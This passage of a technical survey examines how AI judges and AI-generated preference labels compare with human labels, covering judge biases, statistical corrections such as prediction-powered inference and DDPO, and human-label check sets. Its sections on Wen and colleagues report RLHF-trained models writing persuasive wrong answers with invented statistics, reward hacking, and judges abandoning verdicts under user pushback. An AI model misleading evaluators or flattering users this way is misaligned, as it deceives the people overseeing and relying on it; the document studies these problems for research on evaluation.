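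There are reasons to read the 18.6% cautiously. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities. The scale itself may explain part of the link between steadiness and severity, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has no room to differ by 15 points. Steady annotators may also be wrong, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than rating something in the abstract, so comparisons may suffer less from this problem than scores. Still, a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and harm ratings is hard to explain as random error.

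Another bias appears when raters are short of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with RLHF on tasks with known answers, then asked people to mark outputs from before and after training as right or wrong. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to check an answer and its supporting argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The table shows how often people approved a wrong answer.

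| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but their wrong answers were more convincing, with invented statistics, selective quotations and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Some of their wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that the evaluators wrote.

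*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on Wen and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading task cut each passage so short during training that the model could not have worked out the answer to 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether it was correct.

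Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They used a newer model, gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the reward hacking did not return. The original result therefore seems to depend on more than the shortened passages. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study. They also accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

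The criticism weakens the evidence about RLHF much more than the evidence about the raters. Even before reinforcement learning, the evaluators approved over 40% of the wrong answers to reading questions, although they had the whole passage and earned more for a correct verdict. Regardless of how the later models came to write persuasive wrong answers, those answers deceived most people who had three minutes to check them. The raters were biased toward text that sounds well supported, and adding more raters with the same time limit would not remove that bias.

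### What sways an AI judge

AI judges have their own version of this problem. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a test called JudgeBiasBench to separate bias from simple lack of knowledge. They started with pairs for which people had already picked the better answer, then changed something that should not affect the verdict. For seven of the twelve types of bias, a model rewrote both answers so that the worse one gained a superficial feature, such as a citation or a confident tone, and the better one lost it. For the other five, the researchers changed the setting:

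- They told the judge that most people preferred the worse answer.
- They put "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between the two answers, so that the second looked like a correction of the first.
- They showed the worse answer first.
- They added a statement of the writer's gender to the better answer.
- They added a statement of the writer's race to the better answer.

Where the researchers had altered the answers themselves, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the pairs again and dropped any where it no longer agreed with the human preference. This left 4,504 test pairs. Of the pairs a judge got right before the change, they measured the percentage it got wrong afterwards. The table gives this percentage for the four strongest general-purpose models in the study, all released in 2025.

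| Change | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answer longer | 11.2 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 13.0 |
| Worse answer cites authorities | 3.1 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Worse answer better formatted | 22.1 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 12.2 |
| Worse answer more confident | 5.9 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| Worse answer agrees with or flatters the user | 8.1 | 9.2 | 14.8 | 11.9 |
| Worse answer more emotional in tone | 5.5 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
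| Worse answer more detailed | 1.7 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Majority said to prefer worse answer | 19.5 | 15.1 | 8.8 | 22.6 |
| Worse answer framed as second thoughts | 11.9 | 11.4 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Worse answer shown first | 9.6 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 25.4 |
| Gender stated in better answer | 10.3 | 8.9 | 18.9 | 13.4 |
| Race stated in better answer | 12.7 | 13.7 | 25.5 | 16.9 |
| All changes | 10.2 | 11.8 | 12.3 | 12.4 |

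Judges have improved a great deal since GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model that scored 35.2% overall, and models released since 2025 may do better still. The remaining weaknesses vary by judge. Length misled o4-mini nearly three times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while formatting misled Claude more often than any of the other three judges. Stating gender or race may have had some of its effect because any irrelevant sentence in an answer seems odd. The screening step probably inflates all the judges' scores on the rewritten pairs, since it removed those on which the change had misled Gemini 2.5 Pro.

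Citations in the worse answer misled these four judges in 3% to 11% of cases. These rates are lower than the approval rates in the study by Wen and colleagues, but the two tests are too different to compare directly. The judges compared two answers, one of which people had found better, while the human evaluators had to check a single answer against a long passage.

The figures in the table count verdicts that went from right to wrong, but some also went from wrong to right, and comparing the two helps to separate bias from instability. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 verdicts got worse and 118 got better, a strong bias in one direction that cut its accuracy from 69% to 48%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 got worse and 291 got better, and its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. Many of its reversals therefore look like inconsistency on close calls, which is closer to the way people err. The comparison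 may understate Claude's bias, because the screening step favoured pairs that a strong judge gets right after the change. It also combines all twelve changes, so the total could hide a bias toward formatting.

Zhou and colleagues also trained judges on pairs altered in these ways, which reduced the judges' biases with little loss of general accuracy. This works for biases that someone thought to include in the training data.

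Wu tested whether 15 AI judges would stand by their verdicts. After a judge had given its verdict and reasons, the experimenter calmly told it that it had chosen the other answer. Nine judges accepted this at most 1.5% of the time. In another test, the experimenter reported the verdict correctly but added, "I think Response [opposite] is much better." Across the 13 judges with clean data on this test, the median judge abandoned its verdict 91% of the time. Labelling runs don't normally include this kind of pushback, so the finding matters most for schemes in which a judge has to reconsider its verdict or defend it against another model.

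### Replacing the judge and repeating the question

Switching to a newer judge may not reduce these errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge, comparing Qwen3 models of four sizes, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 series. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only two showed a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and both were between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next one up. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before it.

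The benefit of a larger judge also depended on the material. On LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to fool judges about whether an answer follows its instructions, accuracy rose from 46.3% with the smallest Qwen3 model to 67.8% with the largest. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, it fell from 77.9% to 76.9%. No judge came first on every dataset. If a model's score changes after a developer replaces the judge, the new judge may be more accurate, have different biases, or suit that material better, and the developer can't tell which from the score alone. The same problem arises when one version of a judge labels part of the training data and the next version labels the rest.

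More accurate judges were less biased, but still biased. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32.0% of verdicts on LLMBar for the smallest Qwen3 model and 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7, the newest release in its series. Even MiniMax-M2.7 would give consistent verdicts only if the developer always showed the answers in the same order.

Yang and colleagues found that another possible remedy, asking the judge the same question several times and taking the majority verdict, barely helps. They measured the correlation between a judge's errors on the same pair, where 0 means that each vote is right or wrong independently of the others and 1 means that the votes are all right or all wrong. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges on LLMBar and about 0.7 for the MiniMax judges. Under the formula they use, if a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors have a correlation of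 0.7, a majority of three votes is right about 80.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% for three independent votes. Panels of different models also did worse than independent voting would predict, so judges from different families share some of their mistakes.

Asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly averages out the randomness in its sampling, which is a small part of its error, but doesn't remove its bias. Developers can cancel a bias they know about, as Lee and colleagues did for order by showing the judge each pair of responses both ways around and averaging the verdicts. A bias toward length or formatting needs a different correction, and a bias that nobody has identified goes uncorrected.

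### Reading an agreement rate

Developers often measure a judge by the share of pairs on which it matches a human label. This number is hard to interpret because the human labels contain errors too. Suppose every pair has an answer that most people would prefer, and any one person picks it 80% of the time. Two people then agree on 68% of pairs, since they both pick the popular answer 64% of the time and both pick the other answer 4% of the time. The table shows how often four labellers would agree with one such person.

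| Labeller | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A second person | 68% |
| A judge that always picks the popular answer | 80% |
| A judge that is wrong on a random 15% of pairs | 71% |
| A judge that is wrong on exactly the 15% of pairs where the worse answer has better formatting | 71% |

A perfect judge reaches only 80%, so 71% is better than it sounds. The last two judges both agree with people more often than people agree with one another. Their agreement rates don't show how differently they would affect training. Random errors would mostly average out, but a policy trained on the last judge's labels would learn that good formatting can make up for a worse answer, and would produce more and more of the answers that the judge gets wrong.

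The difference shows up if the developer splits the check set by type of pair. On pairs where the worse answer is well formatted, the last judge agrees with the human label only 20% of the time. A check set of 500 pairs would contain about 75 of these, enough to make the problem obvious to a developer who looked at them separately. If the flaw affected only 1% of pairs, the set would contain about five, and the developer could easily miss it.

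Real measurements show the same difficulty. Yang and colleagues compared judges with people using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). On PandaLM, the best judge scored 0.753 and people scored 0.920. On a set of technical support questions, the best judge scored 0.620 and people scored 0.562. The second result doesn't prove that the judge was better than people, because, as the table shows, a judge with a serious bias can also outscore people when people disagree a lot.

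A judge that agrees with humans more often also isn't necessarily harder to mislead. Zhou and colleagues tested two reward models that matched human preferences on 83.1% and 83.0% of unaltered pairs. When the pairs were altered, one reversed 23.3% of its correct verdicts and the other reversed 11.4%.

The example in the table also assumes that human errors are random, but the studies of inconsistent and hurried raters suggest otherwise. If the judge and the people who label the check set both favour confident wrong answers, each shared mistake will raise the judge's score. Labels from people who had enough time to check the facts would expose some of these mistakes, but a larger number of quick labels would not.

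Sometimes people disagree because they want different things, and Lambert warns that low agreement between annotators can hide real differences of view. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent and still disagree. Mental-health experts also often disagree when they rate the same answers. In such cases there is no single set of correct labels for the judge to match. A judge with 65% agreement might be making many mistakes, or it might be correctly applying one group's idea of "helpful".

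## What statistics says about learning from biased labels

A developer can buy a hundred or more AI labels for the price of one human label. The extra labels average out noise but not bias, and they make a biased result look more certain than it is.

### Why more AI labels do not remove bias

Suppose that when a plain answer is correct and a well-formatted answer contains a mistake, a person picks the correct answer 65% of the time, while an AI judge picks the faulty one 90% of the time. The table shows how often a majority vote favours the correct answer if every vote is independent.

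| Number of votes | Majority of people is right | Majority of the judge's verdicts is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 3 | 72% | 3% |
| 11 | 85% | 0.03% |
| 101 | 99.9% | practically never |

Individual people are unreliable, but combining their labels partly cancels their errors. The AI judge's errors reinforce one another, so a single verdict from the judge is more likely to be right than the majority of 101 of its verdicts.

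Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap between two answers depends on the share of labels that prefer each one. Human labels on these pairs imply a gap of $\ln(65/35)$, or about 0.6, in favour of the correct answer. AI labels imply a gap of $\ln(10/90)$, or about −2.2, which favours the faulty answer. Increasing the number of AI labels from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error from 0.33 to 0.03, but the estimate remains centred on the wrong value.

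Adding some human labels and weighting them the same as the AI labels doesn't help much either. If people supply 20% of the labels on these pairs, the correct answer wins only 21% of the combined labels (0.2 × 65% plus 0.8 × 10%). People would have to supply about 73% of the labels for the correct answer to win a majority.

### What AI labels cannot reveal

A developer who has only AI labels can't detect this problem. Let $g$ be the probability that a person prefers answer 1 and $\tilde g$ the probability that the judge does. With enough AI labels, the developer can estimate $\tilde g$ as precisely as they like, but the policy should learn from $g$, and the AI labels contain no information about the difference between $g$ and $\tilde g$.

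If an AI judge picks the well-formatted answer 90% of the time, people might also pick it 90% of the time, or they might pick it only 35% of the time. The AI labels would look the same in both cases, so any method that uses only those labels must give the same estimate of the human rate in both and be wrong in at least one. Statisticians call the human rate unidentified here, meaning that collecting more of the same data or analysing it more cleverly can't determine it.

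A second judge adds a second unknown bias. If the two judges disagree, at least one is wrong, but the developer can't tell which. If they agree, they may share a mistake, as Yang and colleagues found and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also reports. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) adds that disagreement between judges causes an error in benchmark scores that adding test items does not reduce.

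Biases that the developer can recognise without asking anyone are an exception, such as a leaning toward the answer shown first, which swapping the order reveals. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) used a Llama model to find the best items in a set with only 120 comparisons. Choosing the comparisons more cleverly raised the share of top items found only from 0.50 to 0.51, because it gave a more precise estimate of the wrong ranking. Allowing for the judge's bias raised it to 0.61, and doing both raised it to 0.82. Most biases have no such test. For example, a longer answer is sometimes better, and only people can say how much length should count.

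### Correcting an estimate with a few human labels

Even a small human check set solves the identification problem, because it measures the gap between judge and people directly. The standard method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, apply it to scoring a model. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new model to an old one. Let $s$ be 1 if a person prefers the new model's answer and 0 otherwise, and let $\tilde s$ be the judge's verdict on the same pair. The developer has $N$ pairs with only an AI label and $n$ with both labels. The estimate is

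$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI label only}} \tilde s_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{check set}} (s_i - \tilde s_i)$$

Suppose an AI judge prefers the new model on 62% of 100,000 pairs. On a check set of 500 pairs that people also labeled, the judge prefers the new model 61% of the time and people prefer it 54% of the time. The judge overestimates the win rate by seven points, so the corrected rate is 55%. If the judge and people agree on 85% of the check set, the standard error of the corrected rate is 1.7 points. The 500 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.2 points, so the judge's labels added as much precision as about 350 more human labels.

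The correction can also make the estimate worse than using the human labels alone. Its error comes mostly from the difference $s - \tilde s$, which varies more than the human labels do if the judge often disagrees with people. Dorner and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the mean of the human labels, with the weight chosen to minimise the variance. With the best weight, adding the AI labels can't make the estimate worse.

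How far a judge stretches the human labels depends on the correlation $\rho$ between $s$ and $\tilde s$. With unlimited AI labels and the best weight, each human label does the work of

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

human labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better if it treats the judge as a black box and draws the check set at random. The calculation is simple if people prefer each model equally often and the judge errs equally often in both directions. The correlation is then the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, so a judge with 75% agreement has $\rho = 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$, and the factor is $1/(1-0.25)$, or 1.33.

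| Agreement with people | Correlation | Factor with the plain correction | Factor with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 0.71 | 1.10 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.50 | 2.78 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 5.00 | 5.26 |

Below 75% agreement, the plain correction is worse than using the human labels alone. Even with the best weight, the gains are modest at realistic levels of agreement. Xu and colleagues measured 75% to 79% agreement for GPT-4o on dialogue and summaries, which would make each human label worth about 1.3 to 1.5 human labels, no matter how many AI labels were added.

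### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues also prove a stricter limit. If the judge agrees with the ground truth no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, and adding the judge's verdicts makes each human label worth at most two. The proof assumes that the judge agrees with the ground truth at least half the time, that it marks each answer simply right or wrong, and that the check set is drawn at random. Dorner and colleagues apply the condition to tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. They call this the evaluation frontier, where a new model may be better than any judge available to test it.

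The factor of 2.78 in the table doesn't contradict this, because it assumes a model score (win rate) of 50% and judge agreement of 90%. Agreement is far above the score, so the condition for the stricter limit doesn't hold. If the score were 90% and the judge still labeled 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong answers correctly, the factor would fall to about 1.6. High agreement means less when one outcome is common. On a model that scores 90%, a judge that marked a random 90% of answers as right would agree with the ground truth 82% of the time. Its labels would have no bias on average, but they would carry no information about which answers are right.

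Comparisons between two similar models usually have win rates near 50%, so the stricter limit rarely applies to them. A judge still needs more than about 85% agreement to exceed a factor of two in these comparisons, and few do in practice. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for GPT-4 as a judge of six chat models, using expert verdicts as ground truth, and it was below two for every model. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B.

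Without any correction, the errors can be much larger. A judge with 90% agreement can overstate one model's score by ten points and understate another's by ten, so it can rank two models in the wrong order unless they are more than 20 points apart. For example, suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, while model B gets the same 80 right and fifteen more. Graded against the judge's answers, A scores 95 and B scores 85, because a model loses a point each time it is right and the judge is wrong, which happens more often with B. In the same way, a policy that becomes better than its judge could lose reward each time it avoids one of the judge's mistakes.

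Dorner and colleagues say it may be possible to get around the limit if checking is much easier than doing, or if there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. They show that if a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the ceiling rises from two to four. They also point out that their results apply to any imperfect evaluator, including poorly instructed crowdworkers, so cheap human labels may need correcting against careful ones too.

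### Correcting the training itself

A developer who trains on AI labels needs a corrected policy as well as a corrected score. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, build the same idea into direct preference optimisation. That method assigns the policy a loss for each pair, which is higher when the label contradicts the policy's own ranking of the two answers. Let $\ell(\pi, \hat z)$ be the loss of policy $\pi$ with the AI label, and $\ell(\pi, z)$ the loss on the same pair with the human label. Their method, called DDPO, finds the policy that minimises

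$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI-labelled pairs}} \ell(\pi,\hat z_j)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{check set}} w_i\,\big[\ell(\pi,\hat z_i)-\ell(\pi,z_i)\big]$$

The sum over AI-labelled pairs is the ordinary training loss, which on its own would train the policy toward the judge's preferences. The bracketed term measures the judge's error: the loss with the AI label minus the loss with the human label on the same pair. Subtracting it removes the judge's bias on average.

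For the pairs from the start of this section, the AI labels give an average loss of $0.10\,\ell_c + 0.90\,\ell_f$, where $\ell_c$ is the loss when the label favours the correct answer and $\ell_f$ is the loss when it favours the faulty one. On the check set, the human labels give $0.65\,\ell_c + 0.35\,\ell_f$, so the bracket averages $-0.55\,\ell_c + 0.55\,\ell_f$. Subtracting it from the AI loss leaves $0.65\,\ell_c + 0.35\,\ell_f$, the same loss that human labels would have given.

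The weight $w_i$ matters when the answers in the check set came from a different model than those in the AI-labelled set. It gives more influence to pairs that are typical of the AI-labelled set. For example, if the model behind the AI-labelled set is twice as likely as the other model to write each of the two answers, the pair counts four times. These weights become unreliable if the two models write very different answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested 13 ways of combining cheap and expensive judges and reports that such reweighting added noise rather than information when the answers overlapped little. A developer can avoid the problem by drawing the check set from the same model as the AI-labelled pairs, which makes every weight equal to one.

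Xia and colleagues also prove a bound on how much expected human reward the trained policy loses compared with the best possible one. With $\tau$ as the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the loss is of order

$$\frac{1}{\tau\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}+\sqrt{\nu}\;\lVert\hat w-w\rVert\right)$$

Here $v$ measures how flexible the policy is, $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, $\lVert\hat w-w\rVert$ is the error in the estimated weights, and $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on the starting model's answer probabilities and on the weights. The term with $N$ shrinks toward zero as the developer adds AI labels, but the term with $n$ shrinks only if the developer collects more human labels or uses a judge that agrees with people more often. Halving it with human labels alone takes four times as many. The last term vanishes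 if both sets of answers come from the same model.

The bound shows that no quantity of AI labels can replace the human ones unless the judge never disagrees with people. It doesn't show how large the loss will be in practice, because it leaves out constant factors and because a language model assigns any particular paragraph a very small probability, which makes $\epsilon$ tiny and $1/\epsilon$ enormous.

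### How well the correction worked

In the main experiment, a small model learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. GPT-4o mini chose between pairs of continuations, and its choices stood in for human labels. Xia and colleagues created imitation AI labels by flipping 40% of these choices at random, then restored the true labels on 20% of the pairs as the check set. A sentiment classifier compared each trained model with the starting model on 5,000 prompts. Xia and colleagues also flipped real human labels from public datasets of summaries and dialogue in the same way. For those tasks, GPT-4o mini compared the models' answers with reference answers. The table gives the win rates, which for summaries and dialogue come from models set to a low level of randomness.

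| Training labels | Sentiment | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped and true labels mixed, no correction | 83.92 | 65.00 | 55.30 |
| Flipped and true labels with DDPO | 93.30 | 78.82 | 67.05 |
| All true labels | 96.14 | 80.37 | 68.02 |

The correction recovered about three quarters of the lost performance on sentiment and about nine tenths on the other tasks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random flips add noise, not the kind of bias that makes AI labels dangerous. If 65% of people prefer an answer, flipping 40% of the labels reduces its share to 53%, and a 90% preference falls to 58%. The flips weaken every preference but reverse none, so with enough labels even the uncorrected method could learn which answer people prefer. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, say that random flips amount to an unbiased labeller.

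Another experiment tested a more realistic bias. A small Qwen model supplied the AI labels, and a much larger one stood in for people and graded the results. The two models agreed on only 62% of pairs. On dialogue, the win rate rose from 72.26% without correction to 79.08% with DDPO, compared with 83.70% when all the labels came from the larger model. The correction recovered about 60% of the loss.

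None of these experiments included a policy trained only on the true labels, which make up a fifth of the data. Such a policy might have done as well as DDPO or better. DDPO uses the plain correction, and the judges agreed with the true labels on only about 60% of pairs. In the win-rate calculation, the plain correction does worse than human labels alone when agreement is below 75%. Roughly the same arithmetic applies to the first steps of direct preference optimisation, when the policy has not yet moved and every label affects it about equally strongly.

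The example with 65% and 90% shows how this can happen. Suppose the check set contains 20 such pairs. Estimating the share of people who prefer the correct answer from the human labels alone gives a standard error of about 11 points. If the judge's verdict doesn't help predict which answer a particular person will prefer, the correction raises the standard error to about 13 points, because it adds the judge's randomness to the noise in the human labels.

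Xia and colleagues also corrected a second training method, IPO, which does not rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. On summaries, the correction raised the win rate from 66.19% to 71.71%. Another version of IPO reached 73.07% without the correction, so the choice of training method mattered about as much as the correction. Giving the human labels extra weight raised the corrected version to 77.55%, still well below the 85.28% reached when all labels were true.

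### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

Frankel and colleagues start from the fact that an unbiased correction can be very noisy when there are few human labels. For the updates that train a model, they find the same kind of limit as for win rates. However many AI labels a developer adds, the variance of an unbiased update can't fall below

$$F = \frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the update from one human label and $\rho$ is now the correlation between the updates that human and AI labels produce. With a small $n$, this floor is high, and an update with a little bias may be closer to the right one than an unbiased update with a lot of noise.

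Their method, ABC-Align, therefore applies only a fraction $a$ of the correction for the judge's bias. If the bias in the judge's updates has size $B$, the best fraction is approximately

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + F}$$

If the judge has no bias, $a$ is zero and the AI labels dominate. If the squared bias equals the floor, the method applies half the correction, and the expected squared error is half that of the best unbiased method. The method relies more on human labels as their number grows. In this case, collecting four times as many cuts the floor to a quarter and raises $a$ from 0.5 to 0.8. The method also needs human labels to choose $a$, because it estimates the judge's bias by comparing human and AI labels on the same pairs during training.

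Frankel and colleagues tested the method with real judges. They trained a reward model on 80,000 comparisons, keeping the original labels for 5% of the pairs and having a weaker reward model label the rest. The table gives the accuracy on held-out pairs. The tuned unbiased correction is an earlier method that adjusts its weight during training.

| Judge's agreement with original labels | Original labels only | All labels pooled | Tuned unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
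|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| 74% | 66 | 68 | 71 | 78 |
| 66% | 66 | 64 | 70 | 73 |
| 50% | 66 | 55 | 66 | 71 |

Once the judge's agreement fell to 66%, pooling all the labels without correction did worse than using 5% of the labels alone. The tuned correction never did worse than the original labels alone, which fits the theory. ABC-Align had the highest accuracy with every judge.

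The ABC-Align results call for some caution. The judge in the last row was an untrained model that agreed with the original labels no more often than a coin toss would, so its labels probably can't explain the five-point gain. Smaller, less noisy training steps might, or variation between runs, which the table doesn't show. Accuracy was also highest with the second-best judge. In a separate test on policies, the "human" labels came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and the AI labels were made by randomly flipping some of those.

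The approach itself also warrants caution because it treats a unit of bias and a unit of noise as equally harmful in each training step. Over many steps, noise partly cancels out, but bias keeps pushing in the same direction. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains and describe a variant that removes it gradually.

### How many human labels a check set needs

The size of a check set depends on the precision the developer needs and hardly at all on the number of AI labels. To estimate a win rate near 50% to within a margin $m$ with 95% confidence, a developer needs about $0.96(1-\rho^2)/m^2$ human labels. The table uses the same assumptions as before.

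| Margin of error | Human labels only | With a judge at 75% agreement | With a judge at 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 380 | 290 | 140 |
| 3 points | 1,070 | 800 | 380 |
| 2 points | 2,400 | 1,800 | 860 |
| 1 point | 9,600 | 7,200 | 3,460 |

Several hundred to a few thousand human labels are enough for most purposes, but very small check sets are risky. If a judge agrees with people on 80 of 100 pairs, its true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Each human label combined with the judge's labels could then be worth anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 human labels used alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that a bias correction inherits any flaws in the statistical method behind it, and some methods are unreliable on small samples.

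Choosing carefully which pairs people label can reduce the number of human labels needed. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well an AI judge's scores track those of people. The method draws 20 random subsets of the data, picks the one on which the judge's agreement with other AI models is closest to its agreement with them on the whole dataset, and has people label only that subset. Across 15 datasets, this cut the average error by 18.7% compared with labeling a random subset, or the number of labels needed by 32.5%. It works only if a subset that is representative for comparing the judge with other AI models is also representative for comparing it with people.

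A random check set can easily miss a fault that affects few pairs. A developer who suspects such a fault can have people label 200 pairs of the affected kind, which measures the judge's agreement with them on those pairs to within about seven percentage points. Finding an unsuspected fault takes a large random sample. The pairs that a routing method sends to people can't replace that sample, because the method picks doubtful pairs, and the judge's error rate on those probably differs from its error rate on the rest.

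The correction also doesn't remove any bias that the judge shares with the people who label the check set. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a similar weakness in methods that need about 100 trusted labels to account for dependence between judges. The methods' estimates remained reliable when the labels contained random errors, but systematic errors could still distort them.

A check set also goes out of date. Dorner and colleagues stress that a judge's bias can vary widely from one evaluated model to the next, so a developer has to measure it again for each. The same applies to a policy in training, because a check set from an early stage contains answers the policy no longer writes. Collecting 1,070 human labels at each of 14 stages, the number of stages Meta used for Llama 2, would require about 15,000 labels.

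## Whether a judge can do without earlier human labels

An AI judge's labels can't be used to measure how far the judge departs from people, but the judge learned to compare answers from text that people wrote, usually from example answers, and usually from human preference labels as well. Supporters of AI feedback make a bootstrapping argument that the judge's verdicts pass on this earlier human data, because people taught it a standard once and it can now apply that standard to new answers at almost no cost.

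In ordinary RLHF, too, the reward comes from a model trained on human labels, as Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. A reward model fitted to 100,000 comparisons may then score millions of answers that nobody reads. An AI judge extends earlier human judgements further, to tasks that its labellers never saw.

How much the argument proves depends on which human data the judge needs. If it needs preference labels, only the first version of the claim holds. The second version holds only if pretraining on ordinary text is enough. This could be true, because reviews, forum arguments and advice columns contain many judgements about what is true, useful or cruel. Researchers can test it with judges that had no preference training.

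### What pretraining supplies on its own

Lambert says AI judging became reliable with the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 were too unreliable to write or supervise training data. Yet these earlier models had plenty of human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chat versions of Llama 2 learned from about 3 million human preference labels. Preference training had not made these models good judges, so GPT-4 probably judged better because of its greater general ability, much of which comes from pretraining.

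Lambert's threshold is a practitioner's recollection, not a measurement, and it isn't a sharp cutoff. Even the small PaLM 2 judge in the Google study gave a useful signal after correction for answer order. The threshold probably fits best when a developer prompts a general model and uses its verdicts without correction.

Prompting a purely pretrained model to grade answers works badly. *ALMA* (2024), a project on training with few annotations, reports that showing such a model a few examples and asking for a score from 0 to 10 gave poor results, which improved after some training on high-quality examples. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters gave only scores of 0 or 10. Its instruction-tuned version gave the same score on 67% to 95% of calls, depending on the task. At that size, comparing the two models can't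 separate what the extra training taught about good answers from the ability to carry out a grading task. A model may be better at distinguishing good answers from bad ones than its responses to a grading prompt show.

Wen, who also led the study of persuasive wrong answers, and colleagues developed a way to get at that knowledge, called internal coherence maximisation. It searches for a set of labels that the pretrained model finds coherent. Take four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. Logic rules out calling a claim and its reverse both true. If the model then sees "honesty is more harmless than lying" marked as true, it can easily predict that the claim favouring correct code is true as well, so the labelling that accepts both scores highest. In symbols, the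 method maximises

$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labels}) \;-\; (\text{number of contradictions})$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, $P$ is the probability the pretrained model assigns to it, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The search starts from about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the same pretrained model on the resulting labels. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models after fine-tuning on labels from different sources.

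| Source of the labels | Judging maths solutions | Judging truthfulness | Judging helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known correct labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | none available |
| Crowdworkers | not tested | not tested | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| The pretrained model's own coherent labels | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |

With prompting alone, the same pretrained models scored about 48%, 60% and 50%. Preference data resembles the last column, where the test labels are the majority view of four people. There, training on the model's own labels beat training on crowdworkers' labels by 2.5 points, which Wen and colleagues call substantial. Because the test set had only 933 pairs and one crowdworker labelled each training pair, it is safer to say that the model's own labels were as good as quick human ones.

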